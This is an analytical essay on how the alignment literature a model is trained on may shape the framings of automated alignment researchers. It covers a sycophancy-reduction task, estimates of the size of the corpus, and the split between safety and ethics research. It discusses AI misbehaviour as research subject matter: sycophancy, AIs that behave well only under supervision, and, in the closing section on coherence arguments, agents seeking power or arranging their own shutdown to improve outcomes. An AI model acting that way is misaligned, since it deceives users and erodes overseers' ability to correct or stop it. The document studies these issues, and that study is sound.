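# The alignment literature as the starting point of AI systems that do alignment research

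## What an AI researcher inherits from the writing it was trained on

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what the people using them want. The term refers to a system's motives, not its skill. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that an aligned system can be too stupid to succeed, and that a system running a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Alignment researchers look for ways that models lie, flatter or cheat, build tests for these behaviors, and try training methods to make them less common.

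AI companies intend to hand a growing share of this work to AI. In 2023, a team at OpenAI set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" because it expected that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help. Working versions now exist. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set such agents to work on ten alignment failures in small models in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

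An AAR is trained on a very large body of human text, including the alignment corpus, which is the public human writing on alignment (papers, forum posts, blogs, transcripts and research agendas). The question is whether this writing determines in advance how the system sets up a problem, and whether later training, instructions or experimental results can change that.

### From text to researcher

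Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict general text one word fragment (a "token") at a time. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, using selected, higher-quality text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training covers everything after that, and consists of fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviour that earns a high score. All of these stages change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The instructions, documents and results that a model reads while it works are its context, and they do not change the weights.

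A small model called talkie is a publicly documented example of most of this process. According to the model page for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its developers pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers taken from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, and used reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge, to make it follow instructions better in chat.

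### One task: sycophancy in a small model

Suppose a user asks a factual question, the model answers correctly, the user replies "Are you sure? I think it is something else", and the model gives way. This is sycophancy, which Chen and colleagues define as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth. They gave their AARs the job of reducing it in Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. Each method gets roughly 30 minutes of training on one GPU. An evaluator then scores the trained model on several public benchmarks and works out, for each one, how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

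closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 on a test with a ceiling of 1 has closed a quarter of the gap. The AAR tries to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that leaves the model's score unchanged on even one benchmark gets zero overall.

One of the proposals shows what comes back. The AAR suggests direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique that trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. The prompt x contains a question, the model's first answer and a stock rebuttal. The preferred reply y_w holds the first answer and the other reply, y_l, concedes. Training minimises

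−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the model, compared with its frozen copy, comes to favour holding over conceding.

Much of the proposal is settled before its first equation. It treats sycophancy as a bad habit of the model that shows when the model reverses its answer and that more training can cure. Another researcher could treat the user's opinion as evidence and ask how much weight a good reasoner should give it. A third might attribute the problem to a cue in the conversation that the model doesn't need, and remove the cue. Each of these is a framing, a way of setting up the problem that determines which questions, methods and measures look relevant.

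### The inherited prior

The chance that a system proposes method m for a task can be split by framing f:

P(m | task) = Σ_f P(m | f, task) × P(f | task)

The inherited prior is the weight a system gives to framings and methods, because of what it was trained on, before it sees evidence for the task at hand. The factor P(f | task) is the weight it gives to a framing f, such as treating sycophancy as a habit. The alignment corpus may have fixed this factor. The factor P(m | f, task) is the weight it gives to a method m within that framing. This covers technical judgement, such as whether DPO or ordinary fine-tuning would better correct the habit.

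The framing weights can strongly affect what an agent proposes. In an example with invented numbers, an agent that thinks of sycophancy as a habit proposes removing the user's opinion from the prompt 1% of the time, while an agent that thinks of it as a stray cue proposes this 50% of the time. If the corpus has left an agent with 95% of the weight on habit and 5% on cue, it makes this proposal about 3.5% of the time. With equal weights and the same engineering skill, it does so 25.5% of the time.

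The formula is a bookkeeping device and doesn't imply that a model computes it. The prior is also hard to measure, because observers see only the proposals, on the left-hand side, and have to infer the framings behind them. For example, an agent could propose DPO because it believes in the habit or merely because it knows DPO is easy to run.

### Knowing a criticism and reasoning without it

A model can learn framings from the corpus, but it also learns facts about the field, such as who introduced DPO and what a given benchmark measures. A wrong fact is fairly easy to correct with a document. The model may also pick up tendencies in its own conduct. LessWrong's *Alignment Pretraining* page describes the thesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, which holds that text about misbehaving AIs makes a model more likely to misbehave. A base model's tendency to act well or badly when cast as an AI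 assistant is called its behavioural prior. Most experiments on the effects of training text measure facts or conduct, so applying their results to framings is an extrapolation, and sometimes a large one.

The difference between learning facts and inheriting framings is clearest when a model has read the objection to a framing and still uses it. A standard objection to scoring sycophancy by reversals is that the user is sometimes right, so a model that never changes its answer is stubborn, not honest. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind these AARs, could very probably state that objection if asked. Yet the data recipe in the DPO proposal, at least in the abridged form that Chen and colleagues print, pairs responses that hold to the first answer with responses that concede, and describes no check that the first answer was correct. The proposal's abstract mentions an "evidence-consistent" stance,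 but the design does not use that idea.

Transformer reports anecdotes of the same pattern from ordinary use, in which users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified at once when they asked about them directly. A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes closer to a measurement, though it tests the history of science, not alignment. The experimenters gave a 20-billion-parameter open model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether, and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the experimenters replaced every identifier but kept the statistics, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Only the relativity case stayed at 100%, because its formula is recognizable whatever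 the variables are called.

The model seems to have remembered which side won without being able to do the reasoning that had picked the winner. Memory may not explain the whole result, however, because the model also scored 83% on two made-up control cases when it saw meaningful names, and made-up cases presumably have no history to remember. Ordinary word meanings may have helped. Even so, a model's ability to recount a change of framing doesn't show that it can make one.

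### Three routes from human writing to the agent

Human writing reaches an AAR through its weights, the literature it reads while working, and the benchmarks people chose for it, all of which are present in the sycophancy task.

An AI researcher starts with what its weights retain from training, then adds what it reads. Before any AAR in the study proposed a method, four other agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of prior work, describing each method in enough detail to reproduce it. Every proposal also had to cite at least five references. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell by nearly nine percentage points, while cutting off internet access caused no detectable drop. Each condition was run only once, and an agent without the survey still has the older papers in its weights. Because the outcome was a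 score, the comparison gives some evidence of how useful the reading was but little evidence about the framings agents took from it.

The benchmarks work differently, because they constrain even an agent with no prior. People defined sycophancy as caving to a stated belief, picked the tests, and named them in the agent's briefing along with hints on what would raise each score. The evaluator loads a set of trained weights, so there is no obvious way to submit a method that edits the conversation before it reaches the model, like the one in the numerical example. If no AAR ever proposes such a method, the training corpus may have nothing to do with the omission.

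### Low-ranked ideas and ideas that never appear

An agent can fail to pursue an idea either because it considered the idea and ranked it low or because it never thought of it. From here on, "blind spot" means a framing or hypothesis that a system never generates.

A language model gives every possible string of text some probability above zero, so saying that it will not produce an idea "at all" can only mean that it won't within any realistic number of attempts. The sycophancy runs tried roughly 150 methods or more. In 150 independent attempts, an idea with a 1% chance at each attempt would turn up with a probability of 78%, compared with 0.15% for an idea with a 1 in 100,000 chance. More sampling is therefore a practical way to find the first idea but close to useless for the second. These figures are only illustrative, since the agents read one another's results and their proposals are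 not independent.

Philosophers of science have argued over the human version of this problem for two decades. Kyle Stanford called it the problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out the case that scientists have repeatedly accepted the only theory they could think of that fitted the evidence well, when a radically different theory that nobody had yet conceived fitted it just as well. Stanford's standard illustration is the sequence from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. He insists that the earlier scientists failed to think of the later theories, rather than considering and rejecting them.

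The failure does the most damage when a researcher draws a conclusion by excluding all its competitors, which Konstantinou's seminar handout *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (2022) calls eliminative inference. Such an inference is only as good as the list of competitors. For example, an AAR that ranks 150 methods and keeps the winner has learned only which of the 150 is best.

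The philosopher Philip Kitcher replies to Stanford that we should worry about a rival explanation only once someone has presented it. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that history gives evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular domains. That objection has some force here because alignment is a young field with no long record of overturned theories. Stanford's induction gives a reason to look for blind spots in the field, but no estimate of how many there are.

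A further argument, made in the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), is that training makes a language model more likely to reproduce the existing paradigm and does not teach it to question that paradigm. This claim is argued rather than measured, and it fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which can reward an unlikely answer that works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that several models trained on similar text may reproduce the same consensus and the same errors, in which case five agents running on one model would be a poor substitute for five researchers with different educations.

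### Why evidence alone may not help

Experiments can settle this only if the right hypothesis is among those being considered. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for Salmonella. She assumes that each dish carries it with a probability of 1% if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five tests come back positive. The chance of that is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one, so if she began undecided, she should now think carelessness more than three million times as probable as care. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, a hypothesis she had not considered and one that would have made five positives certain.

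If she had given contaminated strips a chance of one in a thousand at the start, the five results would have raised it to about 86%. But she had not thought of them. In standard Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis outside the list has probability zero, and Bayes' rule updates by multiplication, so no later result can raise it. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. Good experiments can likewise rescue a low-ranked framing, but with this kind of updating they can't correct a blind spot.

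Wenmackers and Romeijn repair the formalism by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with a positive but unspecified probability. When someone states a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the relative odds of the old hypotheses stay the same. The formalism can then accommodate a new idea, but it doesn't supply one. The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so it doesn't suggest any experiment.

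Evidence can still suggest that every hypothesis under consideration is wrong. Both of the inspector's hypotheses made her results very improbable, so she looked for another. An AAR's leaderboard gives a much weaker signal. The best method in the main sycophancy run closed 26.4% of the gap, and the shortfall could come from a wrong framing, a two-billion-parameter model or a 30-minute training limit. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued over a century ago that a failed prediction shows that something in a group of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Meanwhile the score keeps rising, which gives the AAR no reason to doubt the framing.

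### The counterfactual test

A framing is inherited if a system trained on a different corpus would propose something else, given the same task and evidence. If both systems converge on one framing, the task or the evidence is the better explanation. Something like this test is possible with language models, whereas Stanford could not repeat Newton's education with different books. Because two runs of a single system also differ, the test has to compare many proposals from each system.

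The talkie models come closest to the required design. Their developers trained one model on pre-1931 text and another on modern text, using the same architecture and amount of computation, so a difference between the two is hard to attribute to size or computation. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether such models can arrive at inventions made after their cutoff. It cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

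*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not work reliably. The model still draws on what came later, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. Telling an AAR to ignore the alignment literature would be far easier than training it on a separate corpus, but it probably has the same problem. A separate corpus can also contain text it was meant to exclude. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by asking models about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, where a correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals later text in the training data.

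The pre-1931 cutoff removes too much to isolate the effect of alignment writing, because it also removes everything about computers. A fair test needs two training corpora that differ in little besides their alignment writing. It also needs to hold the survey and the benchmarks constant, so that the effects of what the agent reads during its work aren't attributed to its training. Agreement between AARs and human experts can't replace this test, because it could result from shared reading or from a problem having only one good solution. On deception, for example, Chen and colleagues found that the best human proposal and the best AAR method shared a core mechanism, training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure.

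## What alignment writing consists of and how much of a training set it fills

Anyone building two training corpora that differ only in their alignment writing would have to decide what counts as alignment writing, find it, and work out how much of a training set it fills. The most detailed public inventory comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which gathered papers, forum posts, books, transcripts and wiki entries into one dataset, partly to help newcomers find their way around the field.

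### The 2022 census

Kirchner and colleagues counted these items as alignment research:

| Type of text | Items | Main sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | alignmentforum.org |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | intelligence.org (479), qualiacomputing.com (278), aiimpacts.org (227) |
| arXiv papers | 707 | existing bibliographies, extended by hand |
| Wiki entries | 582 | LessWrong's Concepts Portal (227), Arbital (223), Stampy (132) |
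| Transcripts | 494 | talks and interviews |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 | the Alignment Newsletter |
| Reports | 372 | PDF-only articles (323), distill.pub (49) |
| Books | 23 | |

The rows add up to 6,062 items. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, make up 35% of them, and papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, make up 12%. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also collected 28,252 posts from LessWrong, a broader forum on rationality, philosophy and AI, plus 1,679 papers that alignment papers cite and 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

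The census puts the dataset at 89,240,129 tokens, or about 53.6 million words. That total appears below both the alignment texts and the comparison texts, with no explanation of which rows it includes, and the choice of rows could change it greatly. In *lesswrong 260509*, a crawl of the forum from May 2026 by an anonymous uploader, the average post has 1,324 words. At that length, the LessWrong posts in the census would come to 37 million words, 70% of the total. But in Harley-ml's *lesswrong*, an undated collection of 26,517 posts, the average is 2,035 words, which would make LessWrong alone bigger than the entire census. So the total may leave the forum out. Either way, 89 million tokens is best read as an upper estimate of the alignment writing in the census.

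Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 articles a year on the Alignment Forum and arXiv in 2017 and over 400 by 2022. The number of arXiv papers seemed to fall after 2019, so they suspected their collection was incomplete. They trained a simple classifier on titles and abstracts to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite, then ran it over arXiv's AI section. It picked out another 4,621 papers, more than six times what they had found by hand, and the decline disappeared. The classifier was far from perfect (it scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is flawless), so some of those papers presumably have little to do with alignment, and the size of the literature depends heavily on which papers count as alignment research.

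To map the topics, they converted each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, such that similar texts get similar numbers, and had an algorithm sort the articles into five clusters. They then labelled the clusters themselves:

- alignment foundations (988 articles), which tries to establish basic concepts and formal groundwork;
- value alignment (670), on learning human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them;
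- tool alignment (593), on systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models;
- agent alignment (567), on systems that act in an environment, typically after reinforcement learning;
- AI governance (383).

Theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues concede that choosing five clusters was partly subjective and that articles in one cluster need not share a method or agenda. The clusters therefore group articles by topic rather than framing, so two posts about sycophancy could be in the same cluster even if one treats it as a bad habit and the other as a question about evidence.

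Most authors had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60. In the foundations cluster, the article counts of the five most prolific authors add up to 444, which is up to 45% of the cluster (less if they wrote some together). This concentration matters more for a language model than for a human reader, because a newcomer might read one famous paper and skip a hundred minor posts, while pretraining weights authors roughly by how much text they wrote.

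### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The Shallow Review is an annual guide to technical work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. According to its *Methodology* page, the 2025 edition started from more than 3,000 links and kept about 800, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, everything by about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts under the "AI" tag. They estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year, so much of the increase in links came from a more thorough search. They leave out policy, strategy, misuse and AI rights, and say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about.

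Safety research at the main machine-learning conferences has a different emphasis. In one tally, a language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety, with ethics and fairness in a separate category. The AI safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Agent foundations has 27, or about 1% of the safety papers. Its nearest match in the 2022 census, alignment foundations, was the largest cluster there, with 31% of the clustered articles. Some of the gap comes from differences in categories and years. Even so, a model learning about alignment would encounter a different mix of topics in conference papers than on the forums. The tally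 omits rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts.

A third count comes from a newcomer to the field who had Claude read AI safety papers published since 2020. The project started with about 350 papers, added every paper that cited at least three of them (about 8,000), and had Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about safety. The database has since grown to almost 4,000 papers. Following citations finds papers whose titles don't mention safety, but it misses blog posts and carries over the slant of the first 350 papers.

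All of these counts leave out most of the arguing. The LessWrong crawl contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, which average lengths put at about 61 million and 96 million words. Forum users often object to a post in the comments below it, so a training set with only the posts would contain many framings without the best replies to them. Formal criticism doesn't make up for this, since the Shallow Review found technical critiques "somewhat rare".

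These figures allow a rough estimate of the corpus in 2026. Two large collections of academic papers measured in *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) average about 5,300 words per paper. At that length, 4,000 safety papers would contain some 21 million words. Adding every LessWrong post and comment brings the total to about 178 million words, or 300 million tokens at the census's ratio of five tokens to three words. This total includes all of LessWrong, much of which isn't about AI, but omits books, most blogs and all policy work.

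### The share of a training set

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Larger models use trillions. The alignment corpus is tiny by comparison:

| Estimate of the corpus | Share of 500 billion tokens | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 census, 89 million tokens | 0.018% | 0.0006% |
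| Rough 2026 estimate, 300 million tokens | 0.06% | 0.002% |

In the 15-trillion-token case, the census amounts to one token in about 168,000.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the corpus barely matters. Recipes and football reports teach a language model a lot of English but very little about how to continue a sentence that begins "To reduce sycophancy in a language model, we propose". What matters more for that sentence is the corpus's share of the relevant text:

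topical share = A / (A + R)

where A is the number of tokens in the alignment corpus that bear on the question and R is the number elsewhere in the training set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9 million tokens of alignment writing deal with sycophancy and 3 million tokens elsewhere do. The alignment corpus then supplies 75% of the relevant text, even though those 9 million tokens are only 0.00006% of a 15-trillion-token set. On a question about alignment, most of the relevant text is this text.

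In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training tokens, cut the base model's rate of choosing the misaligned option in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. The rate fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the experimenters had generated no documents. But the experiments measured conduct, not research proposals, and the added text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, about 60 times the census total. The result makes it plausible that a small corpus can shape how a model frames research, but it doesn't show that one as small as the alignment corpus does.

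The topical argument also depends on what counts as relevant. A blocklist in the same experiments flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data as AI-related, about 500 times the census's share. News stories and science fiction can teach a model what to expect of an AI without teaching it how to study one. General machine-learning papers teach study design, and they probably account for much of an AAR's preference for methods such as fine-tuning. The alignment corpus should have the most influence on ideas that few others write about, such as an AI that behaves well only while it is supervised.

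The absolute amount of text matters too. Elazar and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models reason better with terms that appear more often in their training data. An objection that appears in only two comment threads may have little effect on a model's weights, even if nothing else has been written on its subject.

### Copies, filters and repeated passes

The number of tokens on the web is only a starting point for how often a model sees them:

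exposure = tokens × fraction that survives filtering × copies that remain × passes through the data

Alignment writing often appears at more than one web address. Kirchner and colleagues note that people often cross-post blog posts and reports to the Alignment Forum, and a mirror site, GreaterWrong, reproduces LessWrong. Removing repeated addresses, as EleutherAI did for *OpenWebText2*, leaves these copies in because each has its own address. Comparing the text itself catches more copies, but exact matching misses any that differ by even one character, for example in a menu or comment count. Elazar and colleagues matched documents by a fingerprint of their full text, which has this limitation, and still found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open training set, were duplicates. In another set, The Pile, the figure was over 60%, because its makers had deliberately included some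 sources several times.

Filtering can raise or lower alignment writing's share of a training set. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit submissions with a score of at least 3, which it used as a rough sign of quality. Newer filters use a model to score each page. Wettig, Lo and colleagues found in *Organize the Web* that two popular filters change the mix of topics as a side effect, in partly different ways. If a filter kept a tenth of the web but half of all alignment essays, it would multiply their share by five. A filter that gave low scores to speculative essays or forum layouts would reduce it. Developers can compare ways to filter and deduplicate using *DataComp-LM*, which provides a standard pool of 240 trillion tokens.

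Midtraining could matter most because it uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. One pass over the census's 89 million tokens would fill 0.18% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage, ten times its share of pretraining, and five passes would fill 0.9%. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding its synthetic documents only at this late stage produced most of the benefit. A laboratory that wanted a model to know the alignment literature well could repeat it here using little of the stage's token budget. Harley-ml already offers LessWrong posts packaged for pretraining and fine-tuning. It is not publicly known whether any laboratory repeats the literature in midtraining.

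### Counting websites in open training sets

When developers release their data, anyone can check what is in it. Elazar and colleagues extracted the domain from each document's web address and counted the documents and tokens from each domain. This works only if the dataset retains the addresses, as five of the ten datasets they studied did.

They found that C4, a cleaned-up extract of Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), draws on so many sites that even its largest domain, patents.google.com, accounts for less than 0.05% of it. Using a Washington Post tool that looks up sites in C4, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) found that his blog supplied 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total. By word count, the whole 2022 census would amount to about 0.035% of C4, roughly the share of a single very large website. C4 is too old to contain most of this writing.

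Elazar and colleagues report that arXiv makes up more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama. The figure is almost certainly a share of tokens, which is what their chart shows. Twelve percent of RedPajama's 930 million documents would be over 110 million papers, ten times as many as in S2ORC, a collection of academic papers from many fields. arXiv's share is also a poor measure of how much alignment writing the dataset contains, because most arXiv papers are about other subjects.

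Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figures for lesswrong.com and alignmentforum.org in a recent open dataset, but data for estimating them exist. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides domain statistics for 96 snapshots of the archive and lists of web addresses from three training sets. One of the lists in *LLM-training-URLs* (nhagar, 2024) covers Falcon RefinedWeb and has 968 million rows. If that dataset contained each LessWrong post from the 2022 census once, those posts would be about 0.003% of its pages. Searching the list would replace this guess with a count of pages, though not of tokens.

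Rankings of the biggest sites can't show how much alignment writing a training set contains. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset* lists the most common domains among web pages that scored highly for usefulness on a test of academic knowledge. Stack Overflow leads the engineering list with 2.4% of pages, and neither alignment forum appears on any list. But the last site on the science list has 40,781 pages, so LessWrong, which had only 45,933 posts by May 2026, would barely have made that list even if every post had passed the filter.

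Open datasets can also differ from commercial ones in which alignment writing they include. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The uploader of the LessWrong crawl could not identify a licence for the forum's content, so a dataset restricted by licence in this way would probably exclude most of the forum but include openly licensed papers.

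### What laboratories disclose

Frontier laboratories do not publish the mixtures they train on. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes most language-model training datasets as closed, although OpenAI disclosed that Common Crawl supplied 80% of the data for GPT-3. Elazar and colleagues complain that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Developers who release a model's weights may also reveal little about its training data. Thinking Machines Lab trained its open-weights model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, and Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the data documentation. According to that documentation, the data includes public-domain content and content that may be protected by intellectual property law, which is true of nearly any large sample of the web.

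Outsiders have to question the models to learn what they were trained on. In the discussion *Are LLMs being trained using LessWrong text*, one user reports that Claude knew details of their posts without searching the web. Another objects that it is hard to tell a model trained on LessWrong from one trained on text that mentions LessWrong. Reproducing a long passage verbatim from an obscure comment would be better evidence, but it would not show how many copies were in the training data, or whether they were used in pretraining or midtraining.

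## Which communities and assumptions dominate the writing

Some views appear far more often than others in the alignment writing that a model is trained on. Researchers who try to make AI systems behave well fall roughly into two communities, which define the problem differently. AI safety researchers mostly ask how to keep a capable system under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly ask whether a system already in use treats people justly.

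In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the safety community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent AI could end humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into technical problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The ethics community draws on critical theory and the social study of technology, and works on fairness, accountability and transparency.

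If a hiring system rejects too many women, a safety researcher might say that its developers gave it the wrong objective, such as imitating past hiring decisions, and look for a better one. An ethics researcher would also ask who decided to automate hiring, whose interests the objective serves and how a rejected applicant can appeal. Some ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. A common complaint about ethics research is that engineers can't build "justice" into a model unless someone specifies it.

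### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those whose main topic was neither. This left 6,442 papers, each of which got a score:

score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

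A paper that scores 1 is labelled pure safety, a paper that scores 0 pure ethics, and anything in between mixed. This gives 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones, so neither community dominates these conferences by number of papers. The labels are crude, because the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", and just one of these could get an ethics paper labelled mixed.

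They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, is measured here as the share of ties that join two authors from the same community. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for ties involving safety researchers and 68.2% for ties involving ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than the other two because a tie between the communities counts once in the total but lowers both communities' figures. Counted this way, the two lower figures imply an overall value of 83.1%.

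The calculation has no separate category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. It also can't cover only pure authors, because any paper shared by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have made at least one of them mixed. It therefore seems to have assigned each mixed author to one side, in which case 83.1% describes which way collaborators lean. Roytburg and Miller overstate the result when they say these authors focus exclusively on one field.

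A percentage like this needs a baseline, because if the two communities were equally large, random labels would put about half of all ties within a community. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two null models, which are randomised versions of it. One keeps every tie but shuffles the community labels among authors, and the other keeps each author's number of ties but reconnects them at random. The real network had significantly higher homophily than either.

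Neither null model removes an effect of the labelling itself. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together must have the same label. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels. Some of the 83.1% is presumably real separation, but the study doesn't show how much.

The evidence about bridges between the communities is weaker. The abstract attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying results rank authors by their number of ties. They give the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers that run through the best-connected authors:

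| Authors | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the safety and ethics labels are replaced with meaningless ones, 86.4% of the paths still run through the top 5% of authors. The concentration therefore comes almost entirely from a few people co-authoring with very many others, rather than from the division between safety and ethics. The distances between authors are also ambiguous evidence of a division. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, less than the 21.5% expected by chance, but the share is even lower for ethics–ethics pairs, at 15.0%.

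The study leaves out preprints and forums, where much of the alignment corpus appears, and it measures who works together, not which ideas they share. A language model can learn from both communities' writing however rarely their members collaborate. The communities' different vocabularies probably matter more for an AAR. A briefing that mentions reward hacking or deception resembles safety papers, so the model may continue it as a safety researcher would, although co-authorship data can't test this.

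### Alignment in language-processing research

Research on language processing contains a third body of work, which overlaps with the other two but has targets of its own. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined 281 papers from the field's main archive about making AI behaviour socially desirable. An algorithm sorted the papers by topic:

| Topic | Papers |
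| --- | --- |
| Learning from and optimising for preferences | 75 |
| Values, morals and culture | 66 |
| Bias and fairness | 45 |
| Safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Personalisation | 25 |
| Transfer between languages | 21 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency in dialogue | 17 |

The topics here include fitting a model to a particular user or language, but not loss of control over a powerful system. The search terms included "preferences", "feedback" and "reinforcement", which probably inflated the largest group. When human annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, they most often chose "underspecified".

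### An agent that maximises a goal

Alignment theory often models an advanced AI as an agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and assumes that the agent acts to make the expected number as high as possible. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this assumption to Steve Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 and to Yudkowsky's later essays. The mathematics goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered an agent choosing between gambles. They required that the agent can rank any two gambles (completeness), that its rankings never run in a circle (transitivity), that they vary continuously with the probabilities (continuity), and that mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change their order (independence). An agent that meets these conditions has some utility function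 u such that

it weakly prefers A to B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)]

The usual argument for the conditions is that an agent loses something by violating them. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started with less money. According to the argument, a capable AI that wouldn't let anyone exploit it this way will behave like a utility maximiser. That is alarming because gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with a wide range of goals.

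Rohin Shah is probably the best-known critic of coherence arguments. His 2018 essay is one of the highest-scoring entries on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, with 52 points. His main objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches forever perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly that history of twitches and 0 to every other history, yet nobody would say that the robot pursues a goal. The theorem therefore can't show on its own that an advanced AI will seek power.

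Elliott Thornley challenges completeness instead. Suppose an agent holds A, has no preference between A and B, and has none between B and a slightly worse version of A. It could swap A for B, then B for the worse A, and end up worse off. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Its preferences are still incomplete, and it has no utility function. Thornley wants to use such gaps in preferences to build agents that have no preference about when they are switched off.

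An agent that can plan ahead may find reasons to control its shutdown switch even if it doesn't care how often it is shut down. Suppose half its runs are lucky and half unlucky, and it prefers lucky runs but has no preference between shutdown and either kind of run. If shutdown happens at random half the time, the result is 25% lucky runs, 25% unlucky runs and 50% shutdown. If the agent instead arranges to shut down exactly when it is unlucky, it gets 50% lucky runs and 50% shutdown.

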